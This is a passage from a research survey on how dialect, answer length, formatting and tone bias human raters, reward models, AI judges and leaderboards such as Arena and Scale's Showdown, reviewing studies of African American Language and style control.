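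*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies, both with US participants, of which annotators give such labels. In one, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, of which five expressed prejudice against Black people, five used AAL and five contained swearing. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people rated each post.

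The participants also completed a scale of racist beliefs, with items about resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality. Other scales measured traditionalism, empathy, support for offensive speech, and the belief that there is one correct way to use English.

Participants who scored higher on racist beliefs were less likely to rate the anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate the AAL posts as toxic, as were more conservative participants. In the study with 15 posts, racist beliefs correlated with ratings of the anti-Black posts at −0.51 for offensiveness and −0.57 for racism. General strictness cannot explain these results, because a strict rater would rate both kinds of post as highly toxic.

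The two studies can show how raters differ, but they are less suited to measuring how much AAL itself raises a toxicity rating, because the AAL posts had different content from the other posts. In the larger set, an automatic detector had also selected the AAL posts, probably with some mistakes. Sap and colleagues also compared people's ratings with scores from Perspective API, a popular system for detecting toxic text. On anti-Black posts, its scores were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, though the comparison does not show how that pattern arose.

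### From toxicity and grades to helpfulness

None of these experiments on voices, essays and tweets asked people to choose the more helpful of two answers that differed only in dialect. The essay experiment comes closest, because its raters judged the overall quality of a text and compared it with a model essay. Its results suggest that an AAL answer would lose more than half of its comparisons with an equivalent SAE answer. They are a poor guide to the actual percentage, because judging a chatbot's recipe is a different task from grading an exam in formal English.

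Some causes of the bias against speakers may be weaker for AI text. A written answer has no accent, and readers who know a machine wrote it have less reason to imagine an author from a particular social group. But people can react to grammar directly. Dragojevic and colleagues note that someone may consider double negatives illogical without knowing who uses them. Unfamiliar spelling or grammar could also make an answer harder to read, and readers might mistake that difficulty for unclear writing. Helpfulness ratings probably resemble ratings of status more than ratings of solidarity, because a helpful answer has to seem competent.

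Results on toxicity may apply mainly to safety ratings, since most answers to everyday questions contain nothing a reader could find offensive. But Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Rejected Dialects* that people who hear AAL as obscene may also rate it lower when they compare AI answers. This is hard to check because developers disclose little about who rated the answers in most preference datasets. The reward models that Mire and colleagues tested often scored AAL below SAE, but that does not establish that human raters do the same. For their main tests, the researchers translated existing answers into AAL and kept the original preference labels, so nobody had rated the AAL versions.

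AAL may also be so rare in preference data that raters' reactions to it have little direct influence on reward models. Mire and colleagues found few AAL features in RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs for testing reward models. If training data are similar, how a reward model scores AAL must depend largely on what it learned from other text. For example, a learned penalty for misspellings or unusual grammar could also lower the scores of AAL answers, even if no rater had ever compared an AAL answer with an SAE one.

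### Whether AAL speakers want AAL from a chatbot

A low rating for an AAL answer could also come from an AAL speaker who does not want a machine to use the dialect. *Finding A Voice* (2025), a study of chatbots that use AAL, cites an estimate that about 80% of African Americans speak AAL. A developer therefore cannot reliably infer a user's dialect from the user's race, and cannot tell from either one which dialect the user would like a chatbot to use.

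The researchers built text chatbots that write in AAL and spoken chatbots that also have an African American accent. For the text chatbots, they separated generating an answer from expressing it in AAL, because asking a language model to answer in a dialect can also change the content of its answer, through the model's biases about the dialect's speakers. The separation also makes comparisons fairer, because users can judge the dialect without also judging a different answer.

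Whether AAL speakers want a chatbot to use AAL may depend on the setting. Dragojevic and colleagues report that listeners rate low-prestige varieties more harshly in formal settings, such as school, than in informal ones, such as home. An AAL speaker might enjoy AAL from a chatbot when talking about music and still prefer SAE for an explanation of blood test results. That preference could reflect the low status that speakers often give their own variety, a view of how medical information should sound, or discomfort with a machine imitating the community's speech. To tell these reasons apart, researchers would need to ask AAL speakers which answer they prefer and why.

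## Dialect in reward models and AI judges

Reward models are easier than people to test for dialect bias, because a researcher can score the same reply in two dialects and compare the numbers. Mire and colleagues did this with 17 reward models that performed well on RewardBench. Twelve were ordinary reward models, and five were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A DPO model still implies a score for each reply, based on how much training raised or lowered the reply's probability.

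### Replies translated into AAL by rule

Each RewardBench question comes with a better and a worse reply. Mire and colleagues removed the examples containing code, which left 1,843. They then translated the questions and replies into African American Language (AAL) with two sets of ten rules. One set changes grammar, for instance by dropping "is", and the other changes spelling to suggest AAL pronunciation.

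All 17 models picked the better reply less often in AAL than in SAE. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. The models were worse at telling good AAL replies from bad ones. A flat penalty for AAL would not have lowered accuracy, because both replies to a question were in the same dialect and the penalty would have cancelled out. When the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model preferred a refusal to the reply "1234" in the SAE version but preferred "1234" in the AAL version.

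The models also gave the AAL replies lower scores overall. The paired *d* in favour of SAE averaged 0.68 and ranged from 0.44 to 1.03. If the score differences follow a normal distribution, the SAE version scored higher in about 67% of pairs for the least biased model and 85% for the most biased.

All 17 models preferred the SAE reply even when the question was in AAL, so they were not mainly rewarding replies that matched the question's dialect. Mire and colleagues tested this by holding the question fixed and changing only the reply. The average *d* in favour of the SAE reply was 0.57 with an AAL question and 0.62 with an SAE question.

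### A penalty for dialect or for damaged text

The translation rules produce some strange text. AAL-speaking linguistics students rated social media posts respelled by these rules at 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness. In the translated replies, "types" became "tops" and "manage" became "manned". A reward model preferred the wrong answer, 22.5, to a correct one translated as "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", which a human rater might also have struggled to understand.

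If the models were penalising bad translation, the penalty should be smaller for AAL written by people. Mire and colleagues also tested 2,365 pairs with human-written AAL, mostly tweets that human translators had put into SAE. On these pairs, *d* ranged from −0.65 to +0.34. Nine models significantly preferred AAL, six preferred SAE, and two had no clear preference. The three strongest preferences for AAL came from DPO models. The 12 ordinary reward models split evenly, with an average *d* of 0.02.

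The two sets of texts also differ in other ways, which weakens the evidence that the rules caused the penalty. The tweets do not answer a question, so the researchers had to score them with an empty prompt, which is rare in reward model training. AAL may also suit a casual tweet better than an explanation of identity theft.

The translations also run in opposite directions, from SAE to AAL in the RewardBench pairs and from AAL to SAE in the tweets. Translation can itself change a text's score, which is why Reber and colleagues rewrote texts twice in RATE. If translation lowers a text's score by the same amount in either direction, the averages across all 17 models (0.68 for the replies and −0.07 for the tweets) imply a dialect penalty of about 0.3. If the human translations of the tweets didn't lower scores at all, the penalty is about zero. Even this range is rough, because it doesn't account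 for the differences between tweets and chatbot replies.

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave language models reasoning problems in SAE, in AAL, with random typing errors, and translated into other languages. AAL lowered their accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, and none of the other changes lowered it by more than 1.2. Language models therefore seem to have trouble with AAL beyond messy spelling, but this experiment measured their answers, not reward model scores.

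Mire and colleagues showed a large penalty for AAL generated by rules, but did not measure the penalty for AAL as people write it. Measuring that would require AAL speakers to write replies to typical chatbot questions. Researchers could then compare the scores of those replies with those of SAE versions, and of SAE versions containing a similar number of ordinary mistakes.

### Changing only the question

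Yang also tested ten reward models, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, and found much smaller and less consistent effects. Each test used one of 1,200 problems in algorithms, logic, maths or planning, followed by its correct answer. The answer stayed the same, and only the dialect of the problem changed:

gap = R(SAE problem, answer) − R(AAL problem, answer).

On average, five of the ten models gave significantly higher scores after SAE problems, three gave significantly higher scores after AAL problems, and two showed no significant difference. The direction also depended on the task. Across all ten models, scores were higher after SAE problems for algorithms and after AAL problems for logic and planning, with no significant difference for maths. None of these pooled effects exceeded a *d* of 0.25 in size, but the test statistics for individual models imply some larger effects, with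 a *d* of about 0.42 for one Skywork model and −0.31 for one from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Study and texts | What changes dialect | Paired *d* for each model (positive favours SAE) |
|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues, RewardBench, SAE question | Reply | 0.39 to 0.96 |
| Mire and colleagues, RewardBench, AAL question | Reply | 0.34 to 0.85 |
| Mire and colleagues, mostly tweets, no question | Whole text | −0.65 to 0.34 |
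| Yang, reasoning problems | Question | about −0.31 to 0.42 |

These results don't contradict Mire and colleagues, who measured a penalty on AAL replies, whereas Yang's gaps are between two versions of the question. Only score differences between replies to the same prompt shape a policy, so a penalty on AAL replies can teach it to avoid AAL, but a gap between versions of the question can't. Some of Yang's gaps may be arbitrary, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change how well a reward model fits preference pairs. This would also explain why the gaps change sign so easily. They would still matter to a developer who compared scores across prompts, for instance to throw out low-scoring conversations.

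In another test, Yang had the reward models score single words and word fragments as replies to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Those that appeared only in the AAL texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than those that appeared only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless", with an average *d* of 0.24. This rules out a simple penalty on AAL vocabulary. It is weak evidence that the models score AAL higher in general, though, because the words are not matched pairs and "Calculate" is an odd answer in any dialect.

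### Stereotypes about AAL speakers

Research on dialect bias in language models had begun with their judgements of speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the matched-guise technique to 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They put a tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and measured how probable the model considered various adjectives as the next word. For matched tweets, the association of a trait with AAL is

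average of log [P(trait | AAL tweet) / P(trait | SAE tweet)].

A positive value means the model links the trait more with AAL. The prompts never mentioned race, so Hofmann and colleagues call these associations covert stereotypes. The adjectives that GPT-2 and two other early models linked most strongly with AAL included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". On average, the models' top adjectives were less favourable than those Americans chose for African Americans in any of four surveys between 1933 and 2012. When the prompts named African Americans, the models' associations were much more positive.

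The bias also affected decisions. In imaginary trials where the models saw only a statement by the defendant, they chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the statement was in AAL and 62.1% when it was in SAE. Hofmann and colleagues repeated their test of stereotypes with noisy text and with other dialects, including Appalachian English, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

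The paper tested for an effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which had. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the open stereotypes rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The favourability of the covert stereotypes rose from −1.15 to −1.03, but neither this change nor the change in their strength was significant. The gap between open and covert stereotypes widened because only the open ones improved. The comparison therefore doesn't support a statement in the paper that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice. The two models may also differ in ways other than human feedback.

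In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test by doing the preference training themselves. They started from Llama 3 8B, which had a different pattern of bias, linking both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with AAL and neutral ones with SAE. That pattern largely remained after training with each of three methods, and after training on about 75,000 preference examples that GPT-3.5 had translated into AAL. One method used a reward model that Mire and colleagues also tested, which scored SAE replies higher (*d* = 0.58) even when the question was in AAL. A reward model can therefore score SAE replies higher without much changing what the policy associates with AAL speakers. Barnhart and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, so longer or fuller training might do more. Meta's much more extensive training of the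 same model did change the pattern, but the trained model linked nearly all traits with SAE.

Covert stereotypes also appear in later models. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models* (2026) covers ten models from developers in several parts of the world. Nine associated AAL with negative adjectives when the prompt described the speaker as a neighbour, and all ten did when it described a roommate. Yang found that recent models still do worse on questions in AAL. When it could reason step by step, GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the reasoning problems in SAE and 88.0% in AAL.

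### AI judges

An AI judge usually sees two texts at once, which can make its dialect bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 matched pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and articulation. Each model rated the two versions separately and then side by side.

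The SAE tweets scored better on nearly every trait even when rated separately. The gap was largest for traits close to writing quality (a paired *d* of about 0.6 to 0.7 for articulation) and smallest for determination (below 0.2). In the side-by-side test, the effect sizes for DeepSeek-V3 grew by an average of 52%, and most of the gaps for Llama 3.1 8B and a small GPT-4 model also widened. The increase was less consistent in further tests on other Llama models. Telling DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model which tweet was in which dialect widened their side-by-side gaps further.

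Developers who use AI judges to label preference pairs might therefore reduce dialect bias by having the judges score each reply separately. But Kondapally and colleagues did not ask which of two chatbot replies was more helpful, and dialect might not affect a judge's ratings when there are facts to check. AAL is rare in preference data, so such a bias would matter more when judges evaluate a chatbot that users have asked to write in AAL.

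AI judges may be unreliable at that task for another reason. In *DialectLLM* (2026), researchers asked language models to continue conversations in a given dialect and had AI judges decide whether the results were valid examples of that dialect. Even with human annotations for reference, the judges did too poorly for the researchers to treat their scores as absolute measures of quality. A developer who relied on such judges could reward a caricature of AAL without noticing.

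Automated essay scoring is closer to the exam that Johnson and VanBrackle studied, but the evidence on it concerns writers' first languages. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-4's scoring bias did not vary significantly with a writer's first language or gender. We cannot infer from this whether GPT-4 would penalise AAL features as heavily as the human graders did.

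### Other Englishes and other languages

Training can widen the gap in a model's performance between varieties of English even when it improves performance on all of them. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) had language models guess the secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses. The players spoke US, Indian or Nigerian English. Before the models were trained as chatbots, they guessed correctly about 5% to 8% of the time, and accuracy differed by about 1 percentage point between varieties. After training, the gap was as large as 17.1 points.

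Most of the gap came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers before any training on preferences. In one case this step raised accuracy by 29.3 points for US English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. Training on preferences then changed little, although it significantly improved one model's results for US English. The game tests whether a model understands a conversation, so it does not measure which variety a reward model would prefer in a reply.

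Ryan and colleagues also found that, on questions about countries, the Starling reward model scored 99.4% of other countries below the United States, but the language model trained with it did not appear to pick up this bias. A reward model's penalty on AAL replies might likewise affect the language model trained with it less than the reward scores suggest.

For languages other than English, the evidence comes mostly from AI judges. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites several studies in which judges gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data. It also cites evidence that judges favour text they can easily predict, which could disadvantage rare dialects too. Yang found that nine base models gave each token of AAL text, on average, a little over half the probability they gave tokens of the SAE version. AAL may be rarer in training data than its number of speakers would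 suggest, because automated quality and toxicity filters remove it disproportionately, according to research cited in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026).

Unfamiliarity and stereotypes could each lower a dialect's scores. Unfamiliarity alone would lower the scores of any equally rare way of writing as much as those of AAL, but Hofmann and colleagues found that the stereotypes about AAL did not extend to all non-standard text. Other stigmatised dialects can also attract stereotypes. Kondapally and colleagues cite a study by Bui and others in which language models attributed more negative traits to writers of certain German dialects than to writers of standard German.

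### Which dialect a reward model should favour

One answer is counterfactual fairness, a standard Kondapally and colleagues apply, under which a model should give the same rating to two texts that differ only in dialect. The standard is easy to defend for ratings of people's intelligence or for exam grades. A reward model that met it would give equal scores to AAL and SAE versions of the same reply.

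But equal scores would not produce equal numbers of AAL and SAE replies. In the ideal policy, two replies with the same score keep the relative probability they had in the starting model. Suppose that model writes one AAL reply for every 99 in SAE. For the two to become equally common, AAL replies would need to score higher by β × ln 99, or about 4.6β, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Starting models do seem to favour SAE. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six language models tested tended to lean towards SAE continuations even when the preceding text was in AAL.

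Another answer is that the chatbot should mirror the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues regard the pressure towards SAE as a harm, because it treats a white, mainstream speaker as the default. They cite studies in which AAL speakers described the frustration of switching to SAE to get better results from language technology. But this habit makes mirroring hard to put into practice, because an AAL speaker who has learned to write to chatbots in SAE would get SAE back, whether or not they wanted it. Mire and colleagues also warn of cultural appropriation, and note that systems that understand AAL better could be used to monitor the people who speak it.

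They would rather let AAL speakers decide whether a chatbot mirrors their dialect, and the evidence so far suggests that many would not choose mirroring. They note that AAL speakers in *Finding A Voice* rated an AAL chatbot below an SAE one on trustworthiness and on how well the dialect suited its role. But AAL speakers' views of the dialect vary widely, so an average rating is not enough to decide what every speaker should get. The ratings may also partly reflect how well that chatbot wrote AAL.

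The three views differ only on which dialect the reply should use. Under all three, a question in AAL should get an answer as accurate and safe as the same question in SAE, so the 4-point drop in accuracy is a fault if it also occurs with natural AAL. Letting each user choose the dialect of the reply is the simplest way to respect differences among AAL speakers. The reward model would then need to treat a request for AAL like any other instruction, and a general preference for SAE would work against users who ask for AAL.

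## Length, formatting and tone in human votes

AAL is rare in preference data, but almost every pair of answers differs in length, and many pairs differ in formatting. Researchers can therefore use ordinary votes to estimate how much these features affect people's choices, without writing matched pairs. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a large public source of such votes. On the website, anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes.

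### Separating style from strength

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but it gives each model a single strength where a reward model gives each answer a score. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, added terms for style. In the version that LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)).

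Here s_A and s_B are the two models' strengths. Each *z* is the difference between the two answers in one feature (length in tokens, headers, bold text or lists), and each γ is that feature's coefficient. A logistic regression finds the strengths and coefficients that together best fit the votes. A model's strength estimates how the model would do if its answers matched its rivals' in length and formatting.

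The differences are relative. For length,

*z* = normalise[(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)].

LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. A 20-token difference gives a ratio of 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens. LMSYS wanted the second ratio to be smaller because readers would hardly notice 20 extra tokens in an answer that long.

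Chen, Chiang and colleagues added terms for tone and emojis in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025). The table compares the coefficients for length and formatting.

| Feature | 2024, formatting only | 2024, length and formatting | 2025, with tone and emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | not included | 0.249 | 0.2381 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.0201 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.0290 |
| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.0135 |

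When two models are equally strong, a length coefficient of 0.2381 means that an answer one unit longer than its rival wins about 56% of the time. The header coefficient is 0.0290, so an answer one unit higher on headers wins 50.7% of the time.

The size of a unit is less certain, because LMSYS does not define the "normalise" step. It most likely divides the ratio by its standard deviation across all votes, which would make the coefficients comparable. If that standard deviation were 0.3, for example, one unit would mean that one answer was 1.9 times as long as the other. Without such a step, one unit would mean that the other answer was empty.

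Voters seem to respond mostly to length, and much of their apparent preference for formatting arises because answers with lists tend to be longer. The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression included length, while the coefficient for length fell only from 0.267 to 0.249 once it included formatting. The 65.5% win rate of structured answers in the Skywork sample is not adjusted for length, so it may overstate how much raters like structure.

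Even small coefficients can change the order of models with close scores. The next table shows some models' overall ranks in 2024. Several models could share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
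| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, had shared sixth place with much larger models but fell well below them. LMSYS also writes that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change. On hard prompts, Llama 3.1 405B rose from fourth to third, while GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

### Tone and emojis

Chen and colleagues noticed that newer models wrote more expressively, and wanted to know whether this helped them on the leaderboard. They used the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the answers by tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, and "neutral" meant calm and factual.

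Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes and negative ones in 78%. These raw figures probably overstate the importance of tone, because they do not adjust for length, formatting or the strength of the models that write cheerfully. In the full regression, the coefficients were 0.0285 for a very positive tone, 0.0146 for positive, −0.0258 for neutral and −0.0428 for negative. When Chen and colleagues left out length and formatting, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose to 0.0419, so part of the advantage of cheerful answers comes from those features.

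Voters preferred very negative answers to neutral answers 54% of the time, and to mildly negative answers 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users asked for insults, with prompts such as "Roast me", and preferred the model that gave them. The mildly negative class covered dismissive replies, so it may also include refusals, which would lose votes for being unhelpful regardless of tone. The number of emojis had almost no effect (−0.0039).

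After these adjustments, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

### Style control in 2026

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. The controlled version seems to be the usual default, since Arena announced search as an exception. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena found in August 2025 that style affected votes on search answers differently, so it made the version without style control the default for search while it studied the difference.

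Chen and colleagues planned to extend sentiment control to every category, but Arena's published history of its leaderboards lists no separate sentiment-controlled version. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* covers votes from April to July 2025 and found that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time. The style data released with it consist of token and formatting counts.

In May 2026 Arena added two more terms to the regression. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through, and the votes from these showed two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. The new terms estimate both advantages and remove them from the models' scores.

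Removing the advantage of the left-hand side is uncontroversial, since an answer's position on the screen doesn't affect its quality. The advantage for models from the same company is harder to judge, because a model may be better at continuing a conversation that a similar model began. LMArena had found earlier that Gemini models' performance fell less in later rounds when the previous winning answer also came from a Gemini model.

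### Scale AI's leaderboard

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard whose voters are people using Scale's chat application for their own purposes. The application occasionally offers them a comparison between the model they are using and another one, which they can decline before seeing either answer. Each verified user may have only one account.

The voters' median age was 31, and 89% had a college degree. About a third lived in Asia and a quarter in North America. Coding made up 12% of their prompts, compared with 26% in Arena's data from mid-2025, though the two companies classified prompts differently.

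In Scale's regression, answers won more often when they were longer, more formatted or slower to load than their rivals. Arena also found positive effects for length and formatting. The sizes of the effects are hard to compare, because Scale reports no style coefficients and measures length differences in tokens, not as a proportion. In its raw win rates, which do not adjust for the strength of the models, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users could also declare a tie.

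Style control changed the top of this ranking too. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth, mainly because of its long answers, and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. GPT-5 Chat then led Claude Opus 4.1 by 19 points on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Arena's coefficient for one unit of length, 0.2381, would equal about 41 points on that scale.

Scale AI suggests that users may favor slower answers because they take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But models that reason at length before answering are also slower, and in Scale's data the reasoning versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts. Some of the apparent preference for slow answers could therefore be a preference for better ones. Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh, which may have removed part of a real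 advantage.

### Formatting in preference data and reward models

Researchers had linked RLHF to longer answers before Arena introduced style control. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that, in three RLHF settings, longer answers explained most of the rise in reward during training. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the starting models. Singhal's team traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which easily learned length biases from preference data.

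Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) extended this work to formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. They counted features in winning and losing answers, using about 50,000 human votes from Arena and about 208,000 GPT-4 verdicts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses an AI judge to compare models' answers.

| Feature | Human votes: winners | Human votes: losers | GPT-4: winners | GPT-4: losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
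| Average length in words | 192 | 160 | 298 | 200 |
| Answers with lists | 38.8% | 31.7% | 57.2% | 43.0% |
| Answers with bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 32.1% | 9.3% |
| Answers with links | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.42% | 0.20% |
| Answers with emojis | 0.07% | 0.62% | 1.64% | 1.04% |

Humans and GPT-4 both favoured long answers, lists and bold text, and GPT-4 did so more strongly. The paper's abstract says that humans like links and emojis as well, but the human votes do not support this. Emojis were much more common in losing answers. This may be because weaker models used them, since Arena's later regression, which adjusts for model strength, found that emojis had almost no effect. Model strength may also affect GPT-4's apparent preferences, because the stronger of the 258 models in AlpacaEval may use more formatting.

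To test the preferences more directly, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo and four open preference models compare 200 responses containing each feature with responses that lacked it. Bold text won between 89.5% and 99% of comparisons with all five. Emojis won 97% with one model but only 15% with another. Win rates ranged from 27% to 87% for links and from 50.5% to 93.5% for lists. A policy could therefore learn quite different habits depending on which of these models a developer used to train it.

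The paper's best-known result is that it takes little data to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing one of the features from UltraFeedback, which left 71,600 pairs. They then added a few pairs in which an answer with lists always beat one without, trained a reward model on the mixture, and tested how often it preferred lists. They repeated the experiment with bold text.

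| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Win rate of lists | Win rate of bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 77.5% | 88.0% |

About 100 added pairs were enough to move the reward model from no clear preference on lists to clearly favoring them. But lists won in every added pair and the rest of the data contained none, so the model was never trained on a pair in which a list lost. In ordinary preference data, lists are common and often lose, so 100 extra pairs would probably matter much less. Zhang and colleagues also made the added pairs in the same way as the test pairs, so the reward model may have learned other differences that the two sets shared. The experiment is better evidence about links deliberately planted in training data, or about features that are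 rare in it, than about how reward models come to favor lists when trained on ordinary data.

In the first row of the table, the reward model preferred bold text 57.5% of the time even though its preference data contained none. Filtering a feature out of the data may therefore not remove the preference for it.

### Whether longer answers deserve to win

The main objection to style control is that readers may be right to prefer longer or better organised answers. Arena's regression has no term for completeness or clarity, so its coefficients for length and formatting include some of the effect of those qualities on votes. Hu and colleagues found that raters reward information and not mere repetition, which gives the objection some empirical support.

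Style control could penalise a model for being helpful. If one model usually shows its working and another gives only the final result, the regression can attribute the first model's wins partly to length. It then subtracts that advantage from the model's score, even though the explanations left users better informed.

LMSYS accepted this point in 2024. It described its analysis as observational and noted that step-by-step reasoning, for example, could both improve an answer and lengthen it. It planned randomised trials to measure the effect of style directly, but Chen and colleagues' analysis the following year was still observational. A trial could show voters the same content at two lengths, though it is hard to add words without adding information, as it was in the rewriting experiments with reward models.

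Arena also publishes both rankings. The uncontrolled ranking shows which models' answers people prefer as written, and the controlled one estimates which they would prefer if all the answers had the same length and formatting. Neither shows which answers are most accurate or useful. GPT-4o-mini's fall from sixth to eleventh in the controlled ranking means that its style had helped it win votes, but not that voters were wrong to reward that style.

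If a developer treats Arena's whole length coefficient as bias and subtracts it from a reward model's scores, the resulting answers could leave out useful material. The coefficient is better read as a rough upper limit on the bias, and only if the qualities missing from the regression tend to accompany longer answers. Where conciseness is valuable, as in a summary, the true bias could be larger than the coefficient.

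### Differences between voters

A single coefficient also hides disagreement among voters. If longer answers win 56% of the time on average, every voter could be choosing them at that rate. Or three quarters of voters could be choosing them 60% of the time, while the other quarter choose them only 44% of the time and so usually prefer the shorter answer.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) examines how closely individual voters agree with Arena's overall ranking of models. It uses an early Arena dataset of 13,383 users and selects the 115 who had voted at least 25 times. It computes a separate ranking for each person and compares it with the overall one, using only models that the person had seen. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the average rank correlation was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry strengths and 0.43 with Elo ratings, which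 start every model at the same score and adjust it after each vote.

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users. But these users averaged 59 different queries each, and the dataset covers 20 models, so a typical user saw each model only about six times. With so few votes, users' rankings would differ a good deal by chance even if everyone had the same tastes. Bradley–Terry and Elo used the same votes, so the near-zero Bradley–Terry correlation cannot simply mean that users' tastes are unrelated to the consensus. Bradley–Terry estimates become extreme when a model has won or lost all of a user's few comparisons, while Elo's gradual updates limit such swings. Creating artificial users from randomly drawn votes would show how far rankings diverge by chance.

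The study also measured the topics and writing style of users' questions, but not how much each user liked long or formatted answers. Two people could rank models differently because one asks about code and the other about poetry, even if both prefer longer answers. Estimating a separate length coefficient for each person would show whether people differ in their preference for length, but few people vote often enough to do this. On Showdown, users with fewer than 20 comparisons cast 95% of the votes.

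## Formality, jargon and vagueness

Arena and Scale AI both found that longer answers win more votes. The effect of formality is less predictable, because a casual answer can gain votes in one preference dataset and lose them in another. Developers who train a reward model on several datasets at once may therefore give it contradictory labels.

### An audit without a list of features

Researchers usually decide in advance which features to test, and so miss any that nobody thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, find the features first and then test them against the labels. They applied this method to seven datasets:

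- Arena and PRISM
- pairs of Reddit comments, with upvotes as the labels
- HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness
- Community Alignment, where annotators choose among four answers that one model wrote to reflect different values
- PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset
- the preference data for the open model Tulu 3

They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because correctness might dominate those labels.

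The method first turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's list from the other's. The result reflects how the two responses differ, but its individual numbers have no clear meaning. Movva and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that must reconstruct this difference from 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. Because the network has so few features to work with, each one tends to capture a single recurring contrast, such as emojis against no emojis. A feature's value is positive when response A has more of the quality and negative when response B does.

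Next, GPT-5 describes in a phrase how the responses differ in five pairs where a feature is strong. GPT-5 mini then labels which response in each of 300 other pairs better fits that phrase. Movva and colleagues keep the feature if these labels correlate significantly with its values, as they do for about 20 of the 32 features in each dataset. The correlation averages only 0.33, so the descriptions are approximate.

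Finally, a logistic regression relates each feature to the labels:

P(A wins) = σ(α + β*z* + γℓ).

Here σ is the logistic function, *z* is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count, so β measures the feature's link with winning after adjusting for length. Movva and colleagues convert β into the change in A's win rate from pairs where B has the feature to pairs where A has it. Because the order of the responses is random, a change of +14 points means the response with the feature wins about 57% of the time, not 64%.

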